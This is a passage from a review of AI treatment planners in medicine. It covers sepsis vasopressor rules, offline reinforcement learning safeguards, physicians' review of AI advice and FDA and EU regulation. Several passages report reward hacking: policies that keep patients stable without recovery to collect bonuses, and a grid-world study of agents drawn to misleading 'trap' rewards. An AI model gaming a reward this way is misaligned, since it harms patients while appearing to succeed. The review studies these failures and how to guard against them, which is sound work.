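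Murray and colleagues cite a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) across trials of vasopressin and similar drugs. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, that would reduce mortality to 38%, whereas the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 would reduce it to 35%. The two figures measure different effects, because the trials compared drugs and OVISS compared following a timing rule with departing from it. Still, a rule for timing a drug would have to be very good to achieve more than twice the drug's average effect, and Murray and colleagues advise caution for this reason.

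A later analysis of records points the same way. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used two of the three databases on which the OVISS rule was validated. It compared patients who had vasopressin added within three hours of shock onset with patients who stayed on norepinephrine alone. After adjustment, mortality with vasopressin was 1.6 percentage points higher in one database (−7.8 to +5.5) and 6.4 points higher in the other (−30.2 to +25.2), so neither shows a clear effect. In the larger database, vasopressin looked worse at low norepinephrine doses and better at high ones, the reverse of what VASST and OVISS suggest, but those differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Zhang and colleagues warn that their estimate is especially prone to confounding by indication, and they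 cite other observational studies that favour starting vasopressin early.

Their paper contains a useful measurement of over-optimism. They built a small decision tree to choose between norepinephrine alone, added vasopressin and added epinephrine (adrenaline). Estimated mortality under the tree's choices was 27.9% in the patients used to build it but 37.9% in patients held back for testing, which was no better than adding epinephrine for everyone. Ten percentage points of the apparent benefit came from fitting the tree to chance patterns in the data, even though it had only three treatments to choose from.

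The VASSPR trial tests the timing of vasopressin directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate each month between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and waiting until it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Enrolment was due to close in July 2025, and BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 31 July 2026 as the primary completion date. A web search in early December 2026 found no published results.

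VASSPR will not test the learned rule itself, because both of its strategies use a single dose threshold, while the rule also uses the time since shock began, organ failure, lactate and other measurements. Better outcomes with the lower threshold would support earlier vasopressin, but would not show that the rule picks the right patients. A result with no clear difference would also be hard to interpret. The planned 2,050 patients give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 27.6%. An odds ratio of 0.81 would lower mortality to 28.5%. A relative risk of 0.95 would lower it only to 31.4%, and the trial would probably miss a difference that small.

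### Paying for stability

Researchers add intermediate rewards because survival is known only at the end and does not show which decisions mattered. A robust patient may survive poor treatment, and a very sick one may die despite the best care. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) looked for intermediate rewards that would not mislead the policy.

Rewarding stability can teach a system to keep patients stable without helping them recover. Suppose a system receives 1 point for every hour a patient's blood pressure is in the normal range. It receives 12 points for a patient who recovers and leaves after 12 hours, but 48 for one who stays stable on drugs for 48 hours without getting better. Xu and colleagues report that policies trained on a common mixture of survival and stability rewards collected bonuses by keeping patients in a safe state without improvement.

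Xu and colleagues inferred from scores on old records that policies trained on mixed rewards would keep patients stable rather than help them recover, but they did not observe a policy doing this. The mixed rewards tracked survival well but did badly on a measure of improvement per unit of treatment. Xu and colleagues also cite low scores in weighted importance sampling for two other tasks, setting ventilators and dosing kidney replacement. But in the kidney task, the mixed reward scored −35.6, between the two versions of their own method at −34.7 and −39.5, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The incentive to keep patients stable is real, but the evidence that policies acted on it is weak.

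Their method, medR, asks a language model to write a health score, Φ, and pays for changes in it:

reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ × treatment cost

If γ is 1 and treatment carries no penalty, a patient whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.8 earns 0.4 points however long this takes, and a patient who stays at 0.6 earns nothing. The health score shrinks over time, which rewards early recovery, and the last term penalises heavy treatment.

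Xu and colleagues trained sepsis policies on 7,501 patients, with hourly steps and the usual 25 dose combinations. To compare policies trained on different rewards, they scored all of them with another reward, which a different language model had generated:

| Policy | Score for sepsis (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual treatment | −54.5 |
| Trained on survival only | −45.3 |
| Trained on organ-failure score only | −13.1 |
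| Trained on both | −17.7 |
| Trained with medR (best version) | −12.4 |

medR's reported result was 77.3% better than the doctors', but that percentage is based on points from a reward that a language model produced and cannot be converted into lives saved. The simple organ-failure reward did almost as well. Policies trained on hourly measurements may also have an advantage if the scoring reward values similar measurements. The effective sample size may be small, since even among survivors the medR policy agreed with doctors on both doses in only about 28% of steps, and a record could run for 72 hours.

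### Learning the goal from doctors' notes

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) derives its reward from discharge summaries, which doctors write when a hospital stay ends, rather than from a designed formula. A language model read each summary and rated the stay from 1 (died after a rapid and possibly avoidable decline) to 5 (survived and recovered well). The rating separates a survivor with lasting organ damage from one who went home healthy, which a reward based only on survival cannot do.

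Tan and colleagues then trained a network to assign a reward to each state and dose, so that stays with higher ratings would have higher totals. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for two stays, the model's probability that the first was better is

exp(R₁) ÷ [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

Totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Training on many pairs adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the ratings. A pair gets more weight when its ratings are further apart and when its summaries contain more information about sepsis treatment.

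Three clinicians rated 150 summaries and agreed with the language model almost as closely (0.910, where 1 is perfect) as they did with each other (0.917). But doctors write these summaries knowing how the patient fared, and often describe treatment they chose themselves, so the reward may reproduce their explanations of why the patient did well or badly.

Tan and colleagues judged the resulting policy by measuring how far doctors' doses had departed from its recommendations in 25,370 intensive-care stays, with a fifth held out for testing. Larger departures were associated with higher mortality, slower recovery from shock and fewer days free of organ support. The association with mortality was about as strong as for policies trained on survival, and the other two were stronger. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam. Tan and colleagues stress that these associations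 do not show that following the policy would help.

The policy also appeared to achieve good results with less treatment, because patients whose doctors departed from it received more fluid and vasopressor. That finding follows partly from how departure is measured. The policy recommends little treatment for milder cases, so a doctor who gives such a patient a large dose departs further from it, and doctors tend to give large doses to patients who are deteriorating. Tan and colleagues used a policy that chose doses at random as a control, and it showed no consistent pattern. A more demanding control would be a policy of giving no drugs. Departure from that policy is the amount of treatment a patient received, so it too would probably be associated with slower recovery and more deaths.

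## Methods that keep the search close to the evidence

Estimates for the sepsis policies were least reliable where the policies departed from doctors' usual doses. A cancer planner has the same weakness, because its search can reach plans that few past patients received. Developers can limit the search by barring plans with too little supporting data, ranking plans by a pessimistic estimate, training the value estimates to be conservative, excluding some treatments outright, or letting the system decline to recommend anything.

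### Barring plans with too little support

A support rule admits a plan only if doctors have given it often enough to similar patients. If e(a, h) is the estimated probability that a patient with history h receives plan a, the rule is

consider plan a only if e(a, h) ≥ η

If η is 5% and there are 200 similar patients on record, a combination that 12 of them (6%) received passes, while one that three (1.5%) received does not. This rule would have removed the unusual combinations in the earlier over-optimisation example, which had a predicted survival of 85% and a true survival of 40%. A version for sepsis is batch-constrained Q-learning. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) explains that this method keeps a system from assigning values to doses that do not appear in the data.

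A plan can pass the rule and still have an unreliable survival estimate. If 60% of patients would survive the year on a combination that only 12 people received, the survival rate among those 12 has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The probability e(a, h) also comes from a model, which gives a figure even for a patient unlike anyone in the records. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, uses a penalty based on how far a patient's condition and dose are from the nearest recorded cases, and tests it on intensive-care data. This penalty would flag the unusual patient, but patients with similar records may still differ in something nobody recorded.

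### Ranking plans by a pessimistic estimate

A lower confidence bound replaces each prediction with a figure that the true value will probably exceed:

score = predicted survival − k × standard error

In the earlier comparison, a familiar plan had a predicted survival of 66% with an error of 2 points, and an unusual one had 71% with an error of 8. With k = 1.96, they score 62% and 55%, so the familiar plan ranks higher.

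The bound is reliable only if the error estimate is accurate. If the model wrongly put the unusual plan's error at 1 point, that plan would score 69% and be selected. The bound also gives less protection when the search compares many plans. Each plan has a 2.5% chance of a true value below its bound, so among 100 plans with independent errors there is a 92% chance that at least one has a true value below its bound, and the search is more likely to select such plans.

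The glioma study *Predictive Digital Twin for Optimizing Patient-Specific Radiotherapy Regimens under Uncertainty* judges each radiotherapy schedule pessimistically, by its worst simulated outcomes. Its model of tumour growth has four uncertain quantities, including the growth rate and the sensitivity to radiation, and three MRI scans narrow their likely values for each patient. The planner then simulates each schedule 5,000 times and scores it by the average time to progression in the worst 5% of simulations.

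Comparing schedules by the average of their worst simulations, rather than of all of them, can reverse a choice. For example, two schedules might each be simulated 100 times. On the first, the tumour takes 120 days to regrow in 90 simulations and 40 days in the other ten. On the second, it always takes 100 days. The first schedule has the higher overall average, 112 days to 100, but the second has the higher average across the worst five simulations, 100 days to 40.

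In 100 simulated patients, the optimised schedules delayed progression by a median of about six days at the standard total dose of 60 gray, or achieved similar tumour control with a median of 10 gray less. The same growth model produced both the patients and the forecasts, so these gains depend on real tumours behaving as the model does.

### Training the values to be conservative

Conservative Q-learning aims to lower the inflated values that ordinary Q-learning can give to rare doses. It adds a term to the quantity that training minimises. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026), which applies the method to insurers' approval of treatments, writes it as

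loss = prediction error + α × conservative penalty

In the standard version, the penalty is roughly the highest value among all doses minus the value of the dose the doctor gave. If the recorded dose has a value of 40 and a dose that nobody received has a value of 90, the penalty is 50. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the 90, and there are no patient records for that dose to raise its value again. Lowering the value of a common dose would increase the prediction error, so the values of common doses stay closer to the data.

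The penalty discourages unsupported doses without forbidding them. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the method may still assign high values to weakly supported treatments, and includes a "guarded" version for this reason. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) measured how often policies use unsupported doses in ICU-Sepsis, a simulation built from intensive-care records. A dose counts as supported if doctors gave it more than 20 times in a given state. The chance of using an unsupported dose at least once during a stay was 3.6% for a policy from conservative Q-learning and 13.3% for one from batch-constrained Q-learning without an explicit block.

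Conservative training also does little about a familiar action with a misleading reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested this in a grid world where "trap" squares pay a reward but damage the true goal. Singha's method divides each action's value by a measure of doubt:

score = average value ÷ [1 + λ × (½ × disagreement among models + ½ × disagreement among human raters)]

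With λ = 2, a trap with a value of 8 and disagreements of 0.5 and 1.5 scores 8/3, or 2.7. A safe square with a value of 4 and disagreements of 0.1 each scores 4/1.2, or 3.3, so it ranks above the trap.

On the largest grid, the method cut trap visits from about 4,290 to 274, a fall of 93.6%, while conservative Q-learning made about 4,370. Measuring uncertainty without acting on it helped little. On the smallest grid, an ordinary learner made 16.2 trap visits, a learner that recorded both kinds of disagreement made 13.5, and one that also discounted for them made almost none.

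The test favoured the method because Singha programmed one of the three artificial raters to score the traps erratically. Disagreement was therefore high exactly where the reward was wrong, which is not guaranteed with a survival model. The method also did not do well overall, even though it avoided the traps. Its true return on the smallest grid improved from −19.8 to only −4.0, while reaching the goal was worth +10.

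### Exclusions that no prediction can outweigh

The search should exclude some treatments whatever their predicted survival, such as a drug to which the patient has a severe allergy. Subtracting a large penalty from their scores, say 20 percentage points, may not rule them out. If the predictor wrongly gives a forbidden plan 95%, the plan still scores 75% and beats a permitted plan at 71%. A longer search is more likely to find an error of that size.

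A penalty above 100 points would prevent this, since no predicted survival exceeds 100%, but it would have the same effect as an exclusion. When rewards add up over many steps, even a very large penalty may not be enough. In the vasopressin rule's reward, for example, small repeated bonuses could outweigh the penalty for a death.

The software should apply exclusions before it scores the plans. Otherwise a language model may receive a high score for a forbidden plan and write variations on it. Absolute rules are also easier to test, because any returned plan that breaks one is a fault, whatever its predicted survival.

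Penalties are better than hard limits for expressing preferences. The glioma planner has a hard cap on total dose and also applies a very small penalty to each gray delivered within that cap. Without the penalty, it used the maximum dose even for slow-growing tumours, where the extra radiation made no difference to the simulated result.

Exclusions cover only the dangers that someone thought to list. A rule against certain pairs of drugs will miss a harmful combination of three other drugs. Rules can also be too broad, so a physician needs a way to make an exception for one patient and record the reason. If the search could make exceptions itself, the rule would become a penalty again, which a high enough predicted survival could outweigh.

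### Declining to recommend

A system can also defer to the doctor. Gutman and colleagues propose doing so when a patient's probability of receiving a treatment is extreme, or when the range of plausible treatment effects includes zero. For example, the system would recommend a treatment estimated to add between 2 and 9 points of survival, but would defer if the range ran from −3 to 9.

Gutman and colleagues tried this on hospital patients with acute heart failure who developed kidney injury. Doctors had to choose between reducing diuretics, which remove excess fluid, and keeping or raising the dose. Of 530 test patients, 461 had a probability of receiving the second option between 0.21 and 0.9, the range the researchers considered supported. The stricter version also deferred on another 139 patients because the effect was uncertain, so it withheld advice from more than a third of patients.

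The version that deferred only for lack of support had these estimated results, where 100% means that kidney function returned fully to its level at admission:

| Policy | Average kidney recovery |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual choices | 22.1% |
| Reduce diuretics for everyone | 37.6% |
| Model based on decision trees | 40.9% |
| Model based on ridge regression | 45.8% |

Reducing the dose for everyone did about as well as either model, and the differences were not statistically significant. It looked worse on a second outcome, readmission for heart failure within 30 days, where the tree-based policy did better than current care. The two models were also the best of nine tested on the same patients, with estimates ranging from 20.2% to 45.8%, so the optimizer's curse has probably inflated their scores.

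*SAFER* (Shen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set the tolerated error rate for sepsis treatment recommendations. At 10%, the system gives recommendations only for a subset of patients, chosen so that on average no more than a tenth of those recommendations are unreliable. This guarantee holds only if new patients come from the same population as the calibration patients. The method uses doctors' choices as the reference, and treats the choices made for survivors as more reliable than those made for patients who died. It can therefore limit how often the system fails to imitate doctors reliably, but a recommendation that matches what doctors would choose may still be the wrong treatment.

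Deferral does not improve the care of the patients it covers. Gutman and colleagues assume that these patients get their usual treatment and have their usual outcome.

### CaMeWM: a support rule and a margin for noise

CaMeWM, the liver-cancer planner that Gao and colleagues presented in October 2026, combines a support rule with a kind of lower bound. They built and tested it on 79 patients. Fifty had received a mixture of three chemotherapy drugs, and 29 had received beads loaded with one of those drugs, doxorubicin. For each patient, the system works as follows:

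1. It estimates the probability of each regimen from the CT scan before treatment and eight clinical variables, and drops any regimen below 5%.
2. It generates eight possible follow-up scans for each remaining regimen.
3. A survival model converts each scan into a restricted mean survival time (RMST) over 36 months.
4. It recommends the regimen with the highest value of

average RMST − 1.96 × s/√8

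where s is the standard deviation of the eight results. Suppose the mixture averages 110 weeks with s = 8, and the beads average 108 weeks with s = 2. The margins are 5.5 and 1.4 weeks, so the scores are 104.5 and 106.6 and the system recommends the beads.

The margin covers only the chance variation between generated scans. If the survival model overstated survival on the beads by 15 weeks, all eight results would be about 15 weeks too high, and the spread between them would not reveal the error. Generating 800 scans would cut the mixture's margin from 5.5 weeks to about 0.6 but would not reduce the 15-week error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the margin excludes errors in the survival model and in the predicted tumour response. Chance variation was a minor problem anyway, since using 32 scans instead of eight changed the recommendation for only one patient.

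The system never abstained. It could not have, because it abstains only if every regimen's estimated probability falls below 5%, and the probabilities of the two regimens add up to 100%. For two patients, the rule did exclude the regimen that doctors had given them. Every recommended regimen had an estimated probability of at least 36%.

CaMeWM's C-index was 0.615 (95% confidence interval 0.546 to 0.688), about the same as the 0.609 of a Cox model weighted to adjust for doctors' choices. MeWM's developers had reported 0.752 on their own data, but a re-implementation reached only 0.462 on these patients. Gao and colleagues had adapted MeWM to two regimens and a small public dataset, so the result is weak evidence about the original system. It does show that a high C-index may not carry over to a new setting.

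The simpler planners hardly personalised treatment. Two Cox models and the adapted MeWM matched the doctors' choice in 29 of 79 cases, exactly the number of patients who had received beads, and their other scores confirm that they recommended beads for everyone. A basic Cox model with one term for the regimen must recommend the same regimen to all patients, because that term multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor.

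### Estimating the gain without the generated scans

Gao and colleagues estimated how long patients would live under CaMeWM's recommendations with a doubly robust estimator, which combines a prediction of survival with a correction from real outcomes. They calculated it in four steps:

1. They fixed each patient's recommendation, using models trained on other patients.
2. A separate model predicted each patient's RMST under the recommended regimen.
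3. If the patient had actually received that regimen, they took the difference between her outcome, adjusted for censoring, and the prediction for her. They divided it by her estimated probability of receiving the regimen and added the result to the prediction.
4. They averaged the figures for all 79 patients.

Consider a patient who was predicted to live 100 weeks on the recommended regimen and had a 40% chance of receiving it. If the patient received it and lived 120 weeks, the figure is 100 + 20/0.4 = 150 weeks. A similar patient who received the other regimen counts as 100 weeks. These figures mean little for individual patients, but their average can be accurate.

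An example shows why only one of the two models has to be correct. Ten similar patients would live an average of 110 weeks on the recommended regimen, and four of them received it.

| Predicted RMST | Estimated probability of the regimen | Average correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weeks (wrong) | 40% (right) | 4 × (10/0.4)/10 = 10 | 110 weeks |
| 110 weeks (right) | 80% (wrong) | 0 | 110 weeks |
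| 100 weeks (wrong) | 80% (wrong) | 4 × (10/0.8)/10 = 5 | 105 weeks |

The survival model in step 2 uses only clinical data from before treatment, the regimen each patient received and how long they lived. Gao and colleagues left out the generated scans because CaMeWM had used them to choose the treatments. If the scans made beads look more effective than they are, the system would recommend beads too often, and an evaluation based on the same scans would score those recommendations too highly. The ovarian-cancer planner has this problem because its developers tested it in the same digital twin they had used to help train it.

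The 9.60-week gain (0.61 to 18.13) mentioned earlier is the difference between an estimated RMST of 113.22 weeks under CaMeWM's recommendations and 103.62 weeks under the doctors' choices. Forty of the 79 patients had received the recommended regimen. Although the sample is very small, the effective sample size was 37.4, so a few patients did not dominate the estimate as they did in the sepsis example.

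Gao and colleagues estimate the gain only for their own system, not for giving beads to everyone. Some or all of the 9.60-week gain might therefore come from using beads more often rather than from matching the regimen to the patient. Gutman and colleagues recommend testing policies that give everyone the same treatment for this reason, and in their heart-failure study one such policy nearly matched the best models.

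### Faults that caution leaves in place

All five restraints can fail when the records omit a confounder. In the earlier example of fit and frail patients, the aggressive regimen appeared to give 72% survival and the gentle one 57%, although the gentle one was better for everyone. Half the patients had received each regimen, so both would pass a support rule. With 500 patients per regimen, the lower bound for the aggressive one is about 68%, above the gentle one's upper bound of 61%. Conservative training would leave both estimates nearly unchanged because each regimen has plenty of data.

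Sensitivity analysis can help, but only if researchers allow for enough hidden confounding. In the heart-failure study, Gutman and colleagues assumed that unrecorded factors could change the odds of treatment by a factor of about 1.1. In the example, unrecorded fitness changed those odds by a factor of four. If an analysis of the example allowed for a factor of only 1.1, estimated survival would still be at least 70% on the aggressive regimen and at most 59% on the gentle one, so the system would recommend the worse treatment.

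A second fault is a wrong objective, as in the glioma planner. It measures toxicity by total dose, so five daily doses of 10 gray count as equally toxic to 25 doses of 2 gray. In its tumour model, however, the five large doses kill as many cells as 83 gray given in doses of 2. The optimiser therefore favoured large doses with weeks of rest between them. *Predictive Digital Twin for Optimizing Patient-Specific Radiotherapy Regimens under Uncertainty* acknowledges that such schedules may be more toxic to the brain. Averaging over the worst 5% of simulations made the forecasts of tumour growth more cautious but did not change the toxicity measure.

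The uncertainty estimates may also be wrong. Developers often train several models and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty, but models trained on the same records can share the same mistake. Five models trained on the fit-and-frail data would all put the aggressive regimen near 72%. Singha notes that models can agree about a misleading reward and all be wrong, which is why Singha's method also uses disagreement among people. Doctors who all worked from the same incomplete records might also agree and be wrong.

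### What caution costs

Suppose a new drug would give a patient a 70% chance of surviving the year, but only 3% of similar patients have received it. A 5% support rule excludes the drug, and the best remaining plan offers a 62% chance. The rule has lowered the patient's chance of survival by 8 percentage points, and the system's output doesn't show this.

A support rule can remove most of the options in the sepsis simulation, where only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of patient state and dose have enough records to count as supported. It can also exclude some of doctors' own practice, since Alif and colleagues report that the policy that imitates doctors has a 48% chance of using at least one unsupported dose during a stay.

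The effect of those rare doses is unknown, so a simulation has to assume one. By default, ICU-Sepsis assumes that an unsupported dose has the average effect of the supported ones, and a policy that picks doses at random then achieves 78.0% survival, almost the same as doctors. If unsupported doses always lead to death, random dosing achieves 0.8%. Alif and colleagues therefore calculate the full range of survival rates compatible with the supported data. For doctors, the range is 41.6% to 89.2%, while the best policy restricted to supported doses achieves 87.5%. The data therefore do not rule out that doctors' unusual choices make them better than any policy that avoids such choices.

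Under both defaults, an unsupported dose is never better than the best supported one. The simulation therefore cannot show any harm from restricting a policy to supported doses, even if rare treatments save lives in practice. Among comparisons between policies where unsupported doses matter, only 6.6% have the same winner regardless of those doses' effects.

A support rule can also keep a good treatment rare. If doctors follow a planner that never recommends the new drug, few patients receive it, and its share of the records stays below 5%. A randomised trial would provide the missing cases, and the planner could then consider the drug.

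## How physicians review the recommendation and who is responsible

A bad plan can pass all the restraints described above, leaving the physician's approval as the last check before treatment. How well this check protects the patient depends on which faults a physician can recognise from the plan and the information shown with it.

### What a physician can catch

A physician can check a plan against normal practice and what they know about the patient. They will usually notice a drug the patient is allergic to or a dose far outside the normal range. They may also know something that isn't in the records, such as how frail the patient has become or which side effects she refuses to risk.

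An inflated survival prediction is much harder to spot, because the plan can consist of familiar drugs at familiar doses. In the earlier example with ordinary errors, plans that passed a 70% threshold had an average predicted survival of 72% and a true survival of 63%. Physicians would notice this gap only slowly through experience. Among 20 patients on these plans, about 14 would survive the year if the predictions were right, and about 13 if they were nine points too high.

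A plausible plan can still be the worse one. In the fit-and-frail example, doctors were already giving the inferior regimen to half their patients, so nobody would have found a recommendation for it odd.

Physicians may also scrutinise a plan less when it meets a threshold they set themselves. A physician who has decided that 70% predicted survival is good enough would have to reconsider that decision to reject a plan at 71%. This is a conjecture, and setting a threshold could instead increase scrutiny by making physicians think harder about what they want for the patient. None of the experiments found so far let physicians set a threshold and then measured how carefully they checked a plan that met it.

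### Experiments with the AI Clinician

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. Researchers at Imperial College London have studied how far doctors follow sepsis advice like the AI Clinician's.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors each chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 written cases. The doctors saw some cases without help, some with the doses that colleagues had chosen, some with an AI recommendation, and some with an AI recommendation and a simple explanation of which variables had influenced it.

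The AI recommendation shifted doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with having no help, and by 85 ml when it came with an explanation. Seeing colleagues' doses shifted them by 70 ml, which was not statistically significant. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the advice more closely, and several doctors commented that the variables listed seemed physiologically implausible. Nobody knows the right dose in these cases, so the experiment could measure how much the advice influenced doctors but not whether it improved treatment.

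In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would reject dangerous advice. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, charts, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses before and after seeing a recommendation. Four recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe, with extreme underdoses or overdoses. The researchers wrote all six recommendations but told the doctors that a system validated on past records had produced them.

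Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe recommendations because it includes cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion. A nurse also tried to persuade each doctor to accept one of the unsafe recommendations, and two junior doctors agreed.

A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe. If only 1 in 50 were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, 1,000 recommendations would include 20 unsafe ones, and doctors would stop about 17 of them. They would also stop about 284 safe ones, so only about one stop in 18 would prevent harm. The unnecessary stops would do little harm if the doctors' own choices were as good as the system's, but they would cancel much of the benefit of a system that outperformed doctors.

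Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of the 38 doctors looked. The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The four explanations, one of which gave the predicted change in mortality, did not clearly receive more attention when the advice was unsafe, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Festor and colleagues add that doctors looked no more at the chart or monitor after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

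These results suggest that doctors recognised the unsafe doses by comparing them with the doses they expected. That method would not catch a plan that looks ordinary but has an inflated survival prediction. Festor and colleagues warn that using extreme doses may have raised the share of unsafe doses that doctors stopped.

### When the wrong advice looks plausible

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

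This was a diagnostic task with a simulated system and a high error rate, so the figures do not carry over directly to treatment planning. But the radiologists could see the evidence for the right answer, whereas a physician cannot directly observe a patient's chance of surviving the year. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 paper, reports that people defer more to automated advice when it is harder to verify.

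Evidence from 2026 on treatment decisions and clinical recommendations is thinner:

- In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians decided whether to give patients a treatment and then saw the outcomes. They struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI's suggestions. They had only two options and little information about each patient, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated.
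- In a pilot study with mostly nurses, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice overall and more on correct than on incorrect advice.

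Warning physicians that the system can make mistakes may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from a flawed system, though the task used invented tissue samples and an invented disease.

### Two studies without results

Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* is a planned study that would run the AI Clinician in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units. An earlier stage showed the system's advice only to off-duty doctors. The new study would include 64 doctors and patients in total and test whether the system is practical to use before a larger randomised trial measures patient outcomes. The registry entry lists the study as not yet enrolling.

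A randomised trial at the University of Pennsylvania (NCT07025096) concerns a different system. According to Syfrah (2025), a trial-listing site, 350 clinicians were to read eight cases of sepsis and acute lung failure, four with AI recommendations and four with the treatment the patient's clinician chose. The trial began in December 2025 and was due to end in May 2026. The entry, last updated in February 2026, contains no results.

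The trial's main outcome is whether participants can tell which recommendations came from the AI. Participants also rate the recommendations for safety and appropriateness. A system could score well on all three measures by imitating doctors, and so might a plausible plan with an inflated survival prediction. The trial therefore cannot show whether reviewers would catch such a plan or whether patients would benefit from the recommendations.

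### What the reviewer needs to see

A physician who sees only one plan and the figure 72% has almost no way to judge that figure. The table uses invented details for the glioblastoma patient to show what else a system could display. The chosen plan combines radiotherapy with temozolomide and a second drug.

| Information | Example | Use to the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans tried | 23, of which one passed | 70% is a demanding target for this patient |
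| Runner-up | 69%, without the second drug | A milder plan scores almost as well |
| Uncertainty | 72% predicted, 63% after correction for selection | The plan probably falls short of the threshold |
| Similar past patients | 4 received the chosen plan, 150 the runner-up | The evidence for the chosen plan is thin |
| Result at another threshold | At 65%, the search would have stopped at the fifth plan, with a prediction of 66% | The last 18 plans raised the prediction by six points |

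The earlier correction for the optimizer's curse reduces the gap between the top two plans from three points to 0.8. A physician who saw the smaller gap might well choose the runner-up and spare the patient the second drug.

The system should also show who set the threshold and any later changes to it.

No study found so far has tested whether this information improves decisions. The eye-tracking results give some reason for doubt, since doctors gave explanations little extra attention when they needed them most. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that estimates of certainty could even make doctors follow the system's advice more closely. The corrected prediction should therefore replace the raw one as the main figure, so that a physician who reads nothing else still sees 63%.

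### Whether a planner is a medical device in the United States

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exemption in non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). In the version dated 29 January, FDA (2026) lists four conditions, all of which exempt software must meet:

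- It does not analyse medical images, signals from tests or sensors, or patterns such as genetic sequences.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies.
- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

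MeWM, CLARITY and CaMeWM analyse scans, so they would fail the first condition and count as devices if a company sold them for treating patients. The FDA gives software that creates a radiotherapy plan from a patient's images as an example of a device.

A planner that used only written records would be a harder case. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for some software that predicts survival, such as software that estimates one-year mortality after a lung transplant from clinical characteristics and published evidence. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists software that predicts a patient's response to treatment among the FDA's examples of devices, and that description would cover any planning loop. But no example in the 29 January version uses those terms.

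Returning a single plan is a greater obstacle. Cooley explains that the 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one option. The FDA will now tolerate a single recommendation, but only if just one option is clinically appropriate, and the guidance gives no test for deciding this. A developer whose system scored 23 plans and showed one would struggle to argue that the other 22 were inappropriate, so the system would probably count as a device.

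A ranked list of plans could qualify for the exemption if physicians could review the evidence behind it. The FDA's example is software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs using published studies and provides the full study reports. A neural network trained on hospital records would have more difficulty meeting this condition. For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends disclosing the software's inputs, development data, validation results and any missing patient information. It does not mention the number of options the software tried, so a developer could follow these recommendations without telling the physician that the software had tried many.

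### European rules and the 2028 date

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software that informs treatment decisions, whether or not it analyses images. Such software is in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a decision based on it could cause death. An outside body must assess devices in these classes before they go on sale. Software that plans cancer treatment would probably be in class III.

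The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need this outside assessment. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging and human oversight among these duties. The human-oversight rule requires developers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias.

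These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year. According to the law firm CMS, they will apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, have an earlier date of December 2027.

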